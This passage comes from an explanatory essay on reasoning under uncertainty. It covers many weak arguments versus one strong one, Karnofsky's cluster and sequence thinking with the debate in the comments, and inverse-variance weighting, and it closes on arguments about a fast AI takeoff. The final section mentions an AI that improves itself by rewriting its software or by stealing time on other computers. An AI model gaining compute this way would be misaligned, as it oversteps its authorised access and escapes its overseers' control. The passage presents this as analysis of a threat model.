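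A listener who multiplies the six ratios gets 64 to 1. But if the other six considerations were unfavourable, the complete evidence would leave the listener at even odds. The listener doesn't know about the other six, so they have to estimate how likely the advocate was to find six favourable considerations. With twelve to choose from, the chance is about 93% if the claim is true and 18% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5, and the probability that the claim is true is 84%. With twenty to choose from, an advocate could find six about 70% of the time even if the claim were false, so the ratio drops to 1.4 and the probability to 59%.

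None of the six arguments is misleading on its own, and none depends on another. The listener's mistake is to treat selected arguments as a representative sample. People can also mislead themselves in this way, which was Unnamed's worry about Sinick's method. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests using two teams when the stakes are high. One team tries to assess a risk objectively, the other tries to show that the danger is real, and they then criticise each other's work over several rounds.

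### Consilience and varied evidence

Sinick calls the agreement of many arguments consilience, a term from the philosopher William Whewell, who applied it more strictly. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840), Whewell reserved the word for cases in which an explanation drawn from one class of facts turns out to fit a different class as well. He gave Newton's theory of gravitation as an example. Newton had inferred the force from the way the moon and planets disturb one another's motions, and it also accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated.

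This standard partly addresses the selection problem. A theory built to fit the motions of the planets will fit them whether or not it is true, so that fit is weak evidence. The theory could easily have failed to fit the precession of the equinoxes, so its success there is stronger evidence. When someone collects reasons after choosing a conclusion, many of the reasons may support it, but few of them could have counted against it.

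More evidence from the same source can support a conclusion better than varied evidence, although Whewell's standard might suggest otherwise. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found such cases in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), where they considered sources that may or may not be reliable. When a doubtful source repeats a result that it would be unlikely to give by luck, the repetition is evidence that the source is reliable, and this can be worth more than a report from a second doubtful source.

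In a simplified version of their model, a witness sees a line-up of five people, one of whom is the suspect. There is a 20% chance that the witness is reliable, meaning they pick the suspect if and only if the suspect is guilty. An unreliable witness picks one of the five at random. If the suspect is guilty, the chance that the witness picks them is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36. If the suspect is innocent, it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. One pick of the suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, in favor of guilt.

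If two different witnesses both pick the suspect, the combined ratio is 2.25 × 2.25, or about 5.1. The chance that the same witness picks the suspect in two separate line-ups is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.232, if the suspect is guilty, and 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.032, if not. The ratio is then 7.25. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt is 88% if one witness picks the suspect twice and 84% if two witnesses each pick the suspect once.

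The result reverses when the witnesses are more trustworthy or a lucky guess is easier. If a witness has a 50% chance of being reliable and an unreliable one picks the suspect half the time, two witnesses give 90% and one witness twice gives 83%. The result also depends on the unreliable witness guessing afresh each time. If the witness picks the same face again from memory, the ratio stays at 2.25. People who repeat an argument usually repeat its mistakes. The exception Bovens and Hartmann found is therefore more useful for judging instruments and eyewitnesses than for judging theories about the future, where arguments with different weaknesses remain the safer choice.

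### How far to trust the single argument

The comparison so far has taken the strong argument's ratio of 20 at face value. But the person using it may have overlooked a mistake. Ord and colleagues studied this problem in scientific reports that put very low probabilities on catastrophes. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound, and a reader needs the probability overall. Let X be the outcome and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

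P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose X has a 95% probability if the strong argument is sound and 50% if it is not, and the argument has an 80% chance of being sound. The overall probability of X is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 86%. Six independent weak arguments would put the probability well above 86%. If the weak arguments have a correlation of 0.2, the probability is still slightly above 86%, but at a correlation of 0.5 it is below.

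Making the argument more conclusive wouldn't help much. Even if it made X certain when sound, the overall probability would be only 90%, because the argument might be unsound. Checking it would help more. If checking raised the chance that it is sound from 80% to 95%, the overall probability would be about 93%. But if the ratio of 20 already allows for hidden mistakes, discounting for unsoundness counts them twice, and the original 95% stands. The low ratios of the weak arguments may also already reflect how often arguments of that kind fail.

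The probability of X if the argument is unsound is the hardest part to estimate. It should be roughly what the person would believe from everything else they know. Using 50% is convenient but not neutral. Suppose a person would otherwise put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then hears an argument that would make it 95% likely if sound. If they give the argument an 80% chance of being sound, their estimate becomes 78%. Finding a flaw in the argument would return their estimate to 10%, not to zero. The same reasoning applies to an argument that such a catastrophe is almost impossible, so doubts about that argument should raise the estimate.

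Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument changes extreme estimates the most. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. When the report's estimate is moderate, a small chance of error changes it little. They note that doubts about the argument lower extremely high estimates.

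Ord and colleagues collected some indirect evidence on how often careful arguments contain serious mistakes. One estimate was that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. These figures cover everything from fatal flaws to harmless slips, and they come from fields with data and peer review. They support a minimum level of doubt about a long argument on a subject with neither, but they don't establish the right level.

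An argument can have a flaw in its calculation, in its model of the particular case, or in its background theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth had a flaw in the background theory. He calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, based on its temperature and the conduction of heat. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which generates heat inside the Earth, so rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. A commenter on Sinick's post cited the dispute between physicists and geologists over the Earth's age as a case where many weak arguments outweighed a strong one. The geologists had various lines of evidence that the Earth was much older, each less rigorous than Kelvin's physics, and they were right.

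Longer arguments have more places for mistakes. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, started operating, physicists examined whether it could produce a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Their calculation took around 30 steps and put the probability below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the physicists had calculated.

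Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions for billions of years. But people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence that such collisions are safe than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and estimated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, as this one apparently did, so the formula needs a separate probability for the outcome when the argument fails.

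One remedy is to have further arguments ready in case the first fails. When physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could create a dangerous black hole, they first argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. They then argued that if black holes did not evaporate, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that the effects of charged ones would already have been seen in nature. Finally, they argued that if stable, uncharged black holes existed and could swallow the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would already have produced enough of them to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

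If each of three such arguments had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all three fail would be one in a thousand. Unlike the result of Sinick's multiplication, this is close to the probability that matters, because any one of the physicists' arguments would nearly settle the question if sound. A few strong arguments with different weak points are better than one strong argument or many weak ones, though most debates about human affairs lack them.

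### When one argument should win

A single argument deserves to prevail when it is strong and very likely to be sound. Short proofs and counterexamples are the clearest cases. Euler conjectured that nobody could write a fifth power as the sum of fewer than five smaller fifth powers of positive whole numbers. The conjecture extended a pattern that held for cubes, no one found an exception for almost two centuries, and its author had an excellent record. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published this:

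27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

If anyone can check a disproof of one of Euler's claims in a few minutes, the chance of a hidden mistake is close to zero, and it would be absurd to weigh Euler's reputation against it. But even experts may miss an error in a proof of several hundred pages, so mathematicians reasonably look for other signs that the result is true.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, generally agreed with Sinick. In *Model combination and adjustment* (2013), he recommended using several outside views at once and weighting each by its relevance. To choose a restaurant in San Francisco, for example, he might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food, and settle on a Thai restaurant.

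Then someone gives him a miracle fruit. He knows that it contains miraculin, a molecule that binds to the taste buds and makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. He now predicts that he won't particularly enjoy the Thai meal, however good the reviews are.

One fact about taste buds can override all those opinions because it changes what they are evidence for. The reviewers and the friend had not eaten the fruit before dinner, so their opinions are still good evidence of how the food tastes to most people, but weak evidence of how it will taste to him in the next hour. A thousand more reviews would not change the prediction. It would be a mistake to multiply the reviews' usual likelihood ratios, because each ratio should be the one for a person who has just eaten the fruit.

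People often argue this way about AI, claiming that a new mechanism, such as AI systems improving AI, makes past cases a poor guide. If they are right about the mechanism, more past cases won't refute them. But miraculin's effect is simple and well known, and anyone who doubts it can taste a lemon after eating some. Without a comparable test, someone making a claim about AI can't dismiss the historical evidence as confidently, and has to account for the chance that the causal argument is unsound.

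*Model Combination and Adjustment* also has an example from computing. For decades, through several changes of hardware, single processors had become steadily faster at carrying out instructions one after another. Someone relying on that record in 2000 would have predicted further growth, but physics offered a reason to doubt it. The energy used per computation wasn't falling fast enough, so a forecaster could have noticed that chips would soon produce more heat than designers could remove. This heat problem is why the growth broke down in 2004.

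A reader suspected hindsight and asked whether anyone had predicted this. A researcher working for Muehlhauser went through the semiconductor industry's published roadmaps and replied in the comments. The roadmaps had identified the main obstacles years ahead, with quite accurate dates, and had warned that progress might stall between about 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had said that it would. The roadmaps published from 2001 to 2005 still projected speeds that turned out to be far too high, although they described these as targets, not forecasts. The engineers had the right causal argument and understood its parts well, but they did not give it more weight than the trend until the trend had ended.

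## How does cluster thinking differ from sequence thinking?

Sequence thinking bases a decision on one model of the world. Cluster thinking compares the conclusions reached from several perspectives and limits how much the uncertain ones can affect the decision. Karnofsky introduced both terms in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a post published on 10 June 2014 on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was explaining why GiveWell rated its options on several criteria, using something like a poor-to-excellent scale, instead of converting everything into a single measure of good done.

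GiveWell was by then considering causes as different as global health, animal suffering and global catastrophes, partly through GiveWell Labs. Ten weeks after the post, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, as Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014). GiveWell (2017) dates its full separation from the project to June 2017. Karnofsky left in 2024, and the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it still divides its money among "multiple worldviews" rather than committing it all to one.

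### Vaccines or space colonisation

A sequence thinker breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess about each, and accepts the conclusion that follows from those guesses. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives, draws a conclusion from each, and weighs the conclusions against each other. A perspective can be a detailed model or a crude comparison, such as noticing that a plan resembles others that went badly.

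Karnofsky's example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that people will eventually colonise space.

The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar. For Charity A, they divide the reduction in a child's risk of death by the cost of a vaccination. They halve the result in case the cost estimate is too low or the evidence too optimistic, and halve it again for doubts about the charity's competence. For Charity B, they guess how much the research improves the odds of colonisation and how many lives colonisation would be worth. Then they cut the result by 95% because the guesses are so speculative, by 75% for doubts about competence, by 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and by another 95% because charities like A have a better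 record.

These cuts reduce Charity A's estimate to a quarter of its original value and Charity B's to 1/8,000. Charity B's estimate is still higher if it started out more than 2,000 times as high as Charity A's. Karnofsky didn't put numbers on the first estimates, but someone who counts all the people who might one day live in space can easily get a ratio in the billions, so the sequence thinker chooses Charity B.

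The cluster thinker does the same calculations but treats them as one perspective among several. The estimate for Charity A is impressive and unlikely to be badly wrong, which counts strongly in its favour. The estimate for Charity B is higher but much less certain, so it counts for only a little. Charity A also seems better run, experts seem to favour it, and similar charities have done well. The cluster thinker is fairly confident in all of these judgements and chooses Charity A.

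Both people considered the same facts and calculated expected values by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. They disagreed because the sequence thinker let one enormous number outweigh everything else.

### Robustness, sandboxing and regression to normality

A conclusion is more robust the less likely it is to change with more information, more thought or a better model. Karnofsky (2014) compares two ways of making $100 in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a more technical companion to the post. One pays if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays if a certain business goes public, and he knows so little about the business that he lowers his guess from 60% to 50% to be cautious. The expected winnings are $50 in both cases, but an hour studying the company's accounts might change the second estimate to $5 or $90, while an hour studying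 the coin would not change the first.

Sequence thinking treats these two figures alike. A sequence thinker can allow for doubt by adjusting a number, as with the cuts to Charity B, but then uses the adjusted number as if it were well established.

Cluster thinking sandboxes uncertain perspectives, which means it limits how much each can affect the decision, however extreme its claim. In Karnofsky's example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

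Karnofsky thought cluster thinking often goes together with regression to normality, which means requiring more robust support for an argument the stranger its practical implications are. One way to do this is to treat "conventional wisdom is correct and what seems normal is good" as one of the perspectives being weighed. Someone can limit the influence of uncertain arguments without regressing to normality. Karnofsky believed that most people in the world regress to normality far too much, but that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, often do it too little.

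A cluster thinker can sandbox an argument without thinking its conclusion improbable. For example, they may consider space colonisation quite likely but give little weight to a charity's claim that its research will bring it about. Conventional wisdom and expert opinion can't rule out a conclusion on their own, since experts are sometimes wrong and long trends sometimes end suddenly. A robust enough calculation decides the matter in both cluster and sequence thinking.

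### Choosing an action without settling a belief

Karnofsky listed Sinick's "many weak arguments" approach among several ideas that overlapped with his own. But Sinick wanted to find out whether a claim is true, such as the claim that a quantitative degree raises earnings, while cluster thinking is a way of choosing an action. After choosing Charity A, the cluster thinker still has no settled view on how likely colonisation is or how valuable it would be.

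People often decide this way in ordinary life. Karnofsky imagines being offered Apple shares at half their market price. He could be confident that buying was a good idea without assigning a probability to any particular future price.

A person can also use either method without the other. Someone could use Sinick's method to estimate the probability of each step in a chain from many weak arguments, then switch to sequence thinking, multiplying the results and acting on the answer however strange it was. Someone else could use cluster thinking with only two perspectives, too few for Sinick's method, by weighing a single calculation against a single rule of thumb and limiting the influence of whichever was less robust.

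### The case for deciding with cluster thinking

Karnofsky's first argument was that one bad or missing number can ruin a long calculation. Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, depended on ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If each is 65% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the result drops to about one in five million. Forgetting an unlikely condition would also make the estimate far too high.

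Karnofsky expected corrections of this kind to make unusual plans look worse more often than better, because people tend to overlook things that could go wrong. This is plausible for a plan that needs everything to go right. But people reasoning through a chain of steps can also overlook other routes to the same result, or estimate the probability of each step too low. The argument therefore shows that the errors can be huge, but is weaker evidence about their direction.

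He also compared reasoning to prediction software that combines several models. If one model gave an answer ten billion times as high as the others, a programmer would suspect a coding error.

Karnofsky's argument from impaired judgement uses the example of a drunk person who knows they are drunk and has thought of a clever reason to jump from a height. They could discount the reason because they are drunk, but they would have to decide how much to discount it while drunk. An absolute limit on the weight they give uncertain arguments would protect them better. He admitted that the comparison fits less well the better a person's judgement is, but he thought people easily overrate their own judgement.

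Karnofsky saw a similar danger in violent fanaticism, where people use one overriding concern to justify terrible acts. He thought that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends should be, and that a larger claimed benefit is not enough. Cluster thinking helps with this only to a degree. Karnofsky conceded that a fanatic can be as wrong about the robustness of a doctrine as about its conclusions, and that the conventional beliefs protected by regression to normality can themselves be appalling.

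Karnofsky's argument about "unknown unknowns" concerns consequences that nobody has thought of. A sequence thinker judges an action by listing its possible outcomes, but Karnofsky expected most of the impact of donations to come from outcomes missing from any such list. Some rough guides may still help. He thought expert opinion often predicts which side will be favored by arguments a person hasn't thought of, and that actions that violate common-sense morality often turn out badly for unforeseen reasons. He compared this to how an amateur should treat the stock market. The amateur may have a good story about a share, but better-informed people have already set its price, so the story is probably flawed.

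Karnofsky presented these as separate reasons for his view and called the post a "cluster-style" defence. Most of the reasons rest on his impressions of how people reason, and he didn't count how often either style had led to good decisions.

### The case for exploring with sequence thinking

Even so, Karnofsky thought the world needed more of both kinds of thinking, especially sequence thinking. He recommended sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

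Other people can check a chain of reasoning step by step. A rule of thumb like "plans of this sort don't turn out well" often comes from years of experience that the person using it can't fully recall, let alone share. Karnofsky believed GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably done more good by forcing the staff to clarify and debate their views than by showing which charities were better.

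Sequence thinking also produces new ideas, because it lets someone follow an argument while ignoring what most people believe. Karnofsky at first resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important. One was the view among people concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying. He took it for a naive chain of logic, then learned that its supporters had researched it more thoroughly than he had thought.

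He believed that sequence thinking can also lead to deeper understanding. In his experience, people who rely on it ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it better than others do. People who rely on cluster thinking start with reasonable beliefs but improve less with study. A person who understands the causes can also make predictions in radically unfamiliar situations, where evidence from familiar ones is little help.

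Exploring an idea can include acting on it. When Karnofsky and his colleagues started GiveWell, he expected many of their beliefs to be wrong, but he thought the project worthwhile because it would test and improve those beliefs and didn't prevent them from pursuing more promising ideas. By the same reasoning, a person could promote the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for giving more to charity without giving as much as the argument literally implies they should. A wealthy funder could support several causes at once, even if the assumptions that favour one contradict those that favour another.

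Karnofsky thought that relying on sequence thinking alone discourages exploration. The number that dominates a calculation, such as the value of colonising space, is often the hardest to learn more about, so people keep debating it or act on their best guess. If many considerations could change a decision, learning more about any of them is useful. He expected few readers to find this argument convincing.

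The division of labour also affects how people should argue with a cluster thinker. A cluster thinker may find no flaw in an argument and still give it little weight, so asking them to identify the flaw won't help. Making the argument more robust is better, either by improving the evidence for a number that both sides already accept or by finding unrelated support for the conclusion. Karnofsky, for example, knew the basic argument that donations go further in poor countries, but he took it more seriously after learning that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive and that aid agencies had been responsible for eradicating smallpox.

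### Rationalisation

Like Sinick, Karnofsky suspected that someone who gives one unconvincing reason for a belief may have many others. Helen Toner pointed out in a comment on the GiveWell post that this looks very similar to rationalisation, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. She asked how to tell the two apart.

Karnofsky answered that it is often hard, and that he makes the mistake in both directions. When he is unsure, he gives the person's view intermediate weight, and he wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss people who are credible on other grounds. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried at least as much about fooling himself. If he had ten arguments for a view, he could disregard the loss of any one, and critics rarely have the patience to refute several. He recommended rechecking the remaining arguments whenever one is badly weakened.

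Refuting one argument won't expose a rationaliser, because an honest person would hardly become less confident either. For someone who starts at even odds, ten independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 2 each give odds of 1,024 to 1. If one is refuted, the odds are still 512 to 1. After five are refuted, the odds should be 32 to 1, and after all ten, they should be even again. Someone whose confidence stays the same throughout is rationalising, unless new evidence has replaced the old. But this test needs a list of arguments written down in advance, which many cluster thinkers can't provide. Karnofsky accepted that the transparency of sequence thinking is an advantage here for anyone who seeks out criticism.

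### When the uncertain perspective has the highest stakes

Robert Wiblin, another commenter, objected that cluster thinking can ignore huge differences in scale. Suppose people believe that nothing exists beyond the solar system. A charity that promotes space colonisation gets five out of five for its possible impact, but loses overall to a charity that helps people now. Then astronomers discover 100 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars. The space charity already has the maximum score for impact, so the decision stays the same even though the universe is about 10²² times larger than people had thought.

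Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might react the same way. That could be right if the main doubt is whether the charity affects colonisation at all, which astronomy can't settle. Still, the discovery is robust, and a scale that stops at five can't reflect it.

Wiblin also conjectured that cluster thinking improves a person's median outcome but may lower the average. He expected it to fail less often, but in the cases that matter most. Suppose an ordinary project is certain to save one life, and a long shot has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Choosing the ordinary project a hundred times saves 100 lives, while choosing a hundred independent long shots saves 1,000 on average, although about 99 of them fail.

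A cluster thinker who prefers the ordinary project needs a reason beyond doubt about the 1%. If the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in 10,000, the long shot still saves about five lives on average. One possible reason is that people who calculate such large benefits have usually overestimated them.

Karnofsky disagreed that cluster thinking favours the median over the average. He said the drunk person's jump and the fanatic's violence are clearly irrational choices, not good gambles that usually fail. Those examples are convincing because almost everyone already agrees about them, but they don't help much in judging a long shot that might be a good gamble.

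Carl Shulman, also commenting on the post, blamed the extreme results on people often estimating the largest possible benefit of one cause but only the ordinary benefits of another. He argued that the leading causes wouldn't differ by ten orders of magnitude if people made the most ambitious case for each. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gaps, but thought guesses about uncertain quantities could still overwhelm everything else.

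Beckstead raised a more practical case, which seems to involve someone with three reasons to do something, because refusing would be weird, rude and against company policy. The only reason against it is that they can imagine a way it would cause a nuclear meltdown. If certainty alone determines weight, the three trivial reasons outweigh the possible meltdown. Beckstead similarly worried that a well-run, transparent opera charity might rank above an average vaccination charity in charity ratings.

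Karnofsky answered that certainty limits how much weight a perspective can get, and that importance still matters within that limit. Extraordinarily uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly. Under this rule, a cluster thinker would act to prevent the meltdown if the imagined route to it is reasonably credible. The rule sets no threshold for credibility, so two cluster thinkers could accept it and still disagree about the reactor. Karnofsky also endorsed a rule of thumb that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of, which gives the cautious choice some support that doesn't depend on the details of the imagined route.

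### Weighting models by their uncertainty

The technical page is an attempt to express cluster thinking in mathematics. Karnofsky wasn't at all confident that it captured everything important, and he thought it might be badly flawed.

Suppose someone has several models of an action, and model i estimates its value as eᵢ. If they could improve the model, by adding what it leaves out for example, the estimate would change. They don't know how, but they can say roughly how far it might move. Let uᵢ be the standard deviation of the improved estimate, a measure of its typical distance from eᵢ. If the possible improved estimates follow normal distributions and the models' errors are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

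(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting, because u² is the variance. Doubling a model's uncertainty cuts its weight to a quarter. Colin Rust noted in the comments that, when errors are uncorrelated, these weights give the combined estimate the smallest variance of any weighted average. The result requires only finite variances, not normal distributions.

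The formula gives different results for the coin and the business. Karnofsky imagines that only a third of his past bets have paid off, which makes him suspicious of his calculations. For example, suppose each opportunity costs $30 to enter and he expects, based on his record, a return of only $10, with an uncertainty of $20. If the $50 estimate for the coin has an uncertainty of $1, the combined estimate is just under $50, so he should pay. If the $50 estimate for the business has an uncertainty of $60, the combined estimate is $14, which is less than the entry cost, so he should decline.

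Sandboxing also follows from the formula if uncertainty grows with the size of the claim. Suppose we estimate from general experience that a donation does 1 unit of good, with an uncertainty of 1, and a speculative calculation gives 100, with an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is about 1.01. If the calculation instead gives 1,000, with an uncertainty of 1,000, the combined estimate is about 1.001, so the larger claim raises the estimate less.

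Karnofsky applied this to "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger promises to save an astronomical number of lives in return for a small payment. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, since that saves ten lives on average, but he wouldn't pay the stranger. He criticised people who hesitate to give any such claim a probability below one in a million, because they start by admitting confusion but become very confident in a surprising conclusion. If the claim is that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, they calculate that it will save at least 10⁴⁴ lives on average and conclude that it is overwhelmingly valuable.

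The same reasoning could justify ignoring Wiblin's galaxies, because multiplying the value of colonisation by 10²² also multiplies the uncertainty. But that value is weighed against an estimate based on general experience of what donations achieve, and learning that the universe is vastly larger might be a reason to revise that estimate too.

Karnofsky denied that his approach rules out giving to charities that try to avert human extinction. He had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause, and he thought a donor who got to know the people and issues well enough could justify supporting a charity with a very small estimated chance of success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the page and asked him to add that it believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

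### Beckstead's counterexample

Beckstead tested the formula with two models. The first estimates an action's value as 1,000, with an uncertainty of 10, and the second as 10,000, with an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11 / 0.0101 ≈ 1,089

The first model gets about 99% of the weight. Beckstead thought the second should dominate because it implies the value is almost certainly far above 1,000.

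Karnofsky found 1,089 reasonable. He accepted that the second model strongly supports a very high value, but said that the first supports a low value with far less uncertainty. He attributed the feeling that something is wrong to the strangeness of the case, in which the two distributions barely overlap.

The two estimates don't overlap, which is a good reason not to use the formula here. The result is about nine standard deviations above the first estimate and 89 below the second, so both models practically rule it out. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, argued in the comments that when two confident models give radically different answers, it is unlikely that both were unlucky and the truth lies in between. One of them is probably badly wrong, so their user should recheck the assumptions. Karnofsky agreed that rechecking is often useful.

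Other ways of combining the same two models give very different results.

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Inverse variance, errors correlated at 0.5 | 604 |
| Inverse variance, uncorrelated errors | 1,089 |
| Inverse variance on a logarithmic scale, uncorrelated errors | 3,162 |
| Equal chance that either model is the right one | 5,500 |

The lowest figure comes from a version of the formula that Rust supplied for correlated models. It is below both estimates because models with correlated errors tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the second estimate is far too high, the first is probably somewhat too high as well. The logarithmic scale measures uncertainty as a proportion of the estimate. Both models have an uncertainty of 1%, so the first no longer seems much more certain than the second, and they get equal weight.

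Beckstead said his first instinct would have been the method in the last row, which averages the models' estimates, weighting each by the probability that its model is correct. Karnofsky replied that this suits mutually exclusive models, whereas his were different ways of looking at the same question. Cotton-Barratt thought neither picture could be quite right, because no model describes the world entirely accurately and several models rarely give independent information about it.

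### Medians and averages again

Cotton-Barratt also found that the page's worked example reported medians and called them expected values. The example used fat-tailed distributions, which give extreme values a relatively high probability, so the average can be far above the median. One of the three models had a median of 22,545 and an average of about 156 billion. Cotton-Barratt said the example misled people, and Karnofsky added a disclaimer and published the averages.

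Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking does well on the median and badly on average. In the original example, the combined distribution had a median of 961 and an average of 5,289. Karnofsky said that making one model wildly more optimistic and more uncertain had little effect on either, with the median moving to 896 and the average to 5,310. Making a model more robust raised the median to 6,569 and the average to 11,674. In this example, uncertain models have limited influence on the average as well as the median.

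A very uncertain model can sometimes matter a lot, because the page allows two methods of combining distributions. One multiplies them, so a nearly flat distribution, which spreads its probability evenly over a huge range, has almost no effect. The other takes their geometric mean. Cotton-Barratt showed that a nearly flat distribution can then make extreme values much more probable and raise the average without limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on the model with Karnofsky, conceded the point. They had first used multiplication and had forgotten to revise the text after changing methods. Multiplication suits independent models, while the geometric mean assumes that they depend heavily on one another, so how much a very uncertain model can matter depends on how independent the models are.

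Inverse-variance weighting is more defensible when models disagree only moderately. *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) applies it to a programme in Kenya that adds chlorine to drinking water at the source. Direct evidence suggested that the programme reduces mortality by about 8%, and a model based on indirect evidence gave 3.5%. The direct estimate was much more uncertain, so it got only a quarter of the weight, and the combined figure was 4.6%, compared with 5.75% for a plain average. GiveWell's own analysis had instead used a cap, which lowered the 6.1% from its direct evidence to 5.6%, the most it considered plausible. A cap is a simple form of sandboxing, but unlike the weighted average, it does not correct an overestimate that is below the limit.

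When GiveWell picks the programme with the highest estimate, that estimate may be too high, because errors in a programme's favour help to put it at the top. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky seemed to favour Bayesian adjustments for closely related problems but acknowledged serious difficulties in making them formally. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that the organisation mostly deals with the curse by sceptically adjusting the key inputs to its models, and that it plans to check more routinely how sensitive its results are to those inputs. Karnofsky had described adjusting particular numbers as the way sequence thinkers usually handle uncertainty.

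## How does each style treat the argument for a fast takeoff?

A sequence thinker combines estimates for each link in the argument for a fast takeoff and acts on the result, while a cluster thinker weights the whole argument by how well established its links are. A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that happens too quickly for society to adjust along the way. The term describes only speed, so people could come through one unharmed.

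Yudkowsky and Hanson had almost no measurements to use when they debated fast takeoff in 2008. Researchers now have some, and they use them differently depending on which of the two styles they reason in.

### The argument link by link

The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

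Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated fast takeoff as an open question about how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to build better AI. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows by itself if each leads to more than one.

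In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones immediately, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback process thus depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds, though Yudkowsky didn't claim that AI would behave like uranium.

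He described three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, so millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. In an "explosion", an AI quickly reinvests its gains by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other computers, without waiting for new chip factories. He argued for the explosion partly on the grounds that human evolution hadn't needed exponentially more time for each large gain in intelligence. He added that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could.

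The argument for the explosion has four links, and some are easier to replace than others.

| Link | Does a fast takeoff need it? |
|---|---|
| AI can do AI research. | Yes, if AI research is to drive the takeoff. But many systems and people can share the work, and no single program has to rewrite itself. |
| Returns to that research stay high. | Not always. A large one-time speed-up could be enough. |
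| Hardware and experiments do not hold it back. | Not always. AI could also improve the supply of chips. |
| Growth outruns society's response. | Yes, by definition. |

AI could also surpass people without improving itself much. In a 2012 survey that Yudkowsky recommended, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed advantages software has over brains, including that people can copy it and run it on more hardware.

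### Is an intelligence explosion conjunctive or disjunctive?

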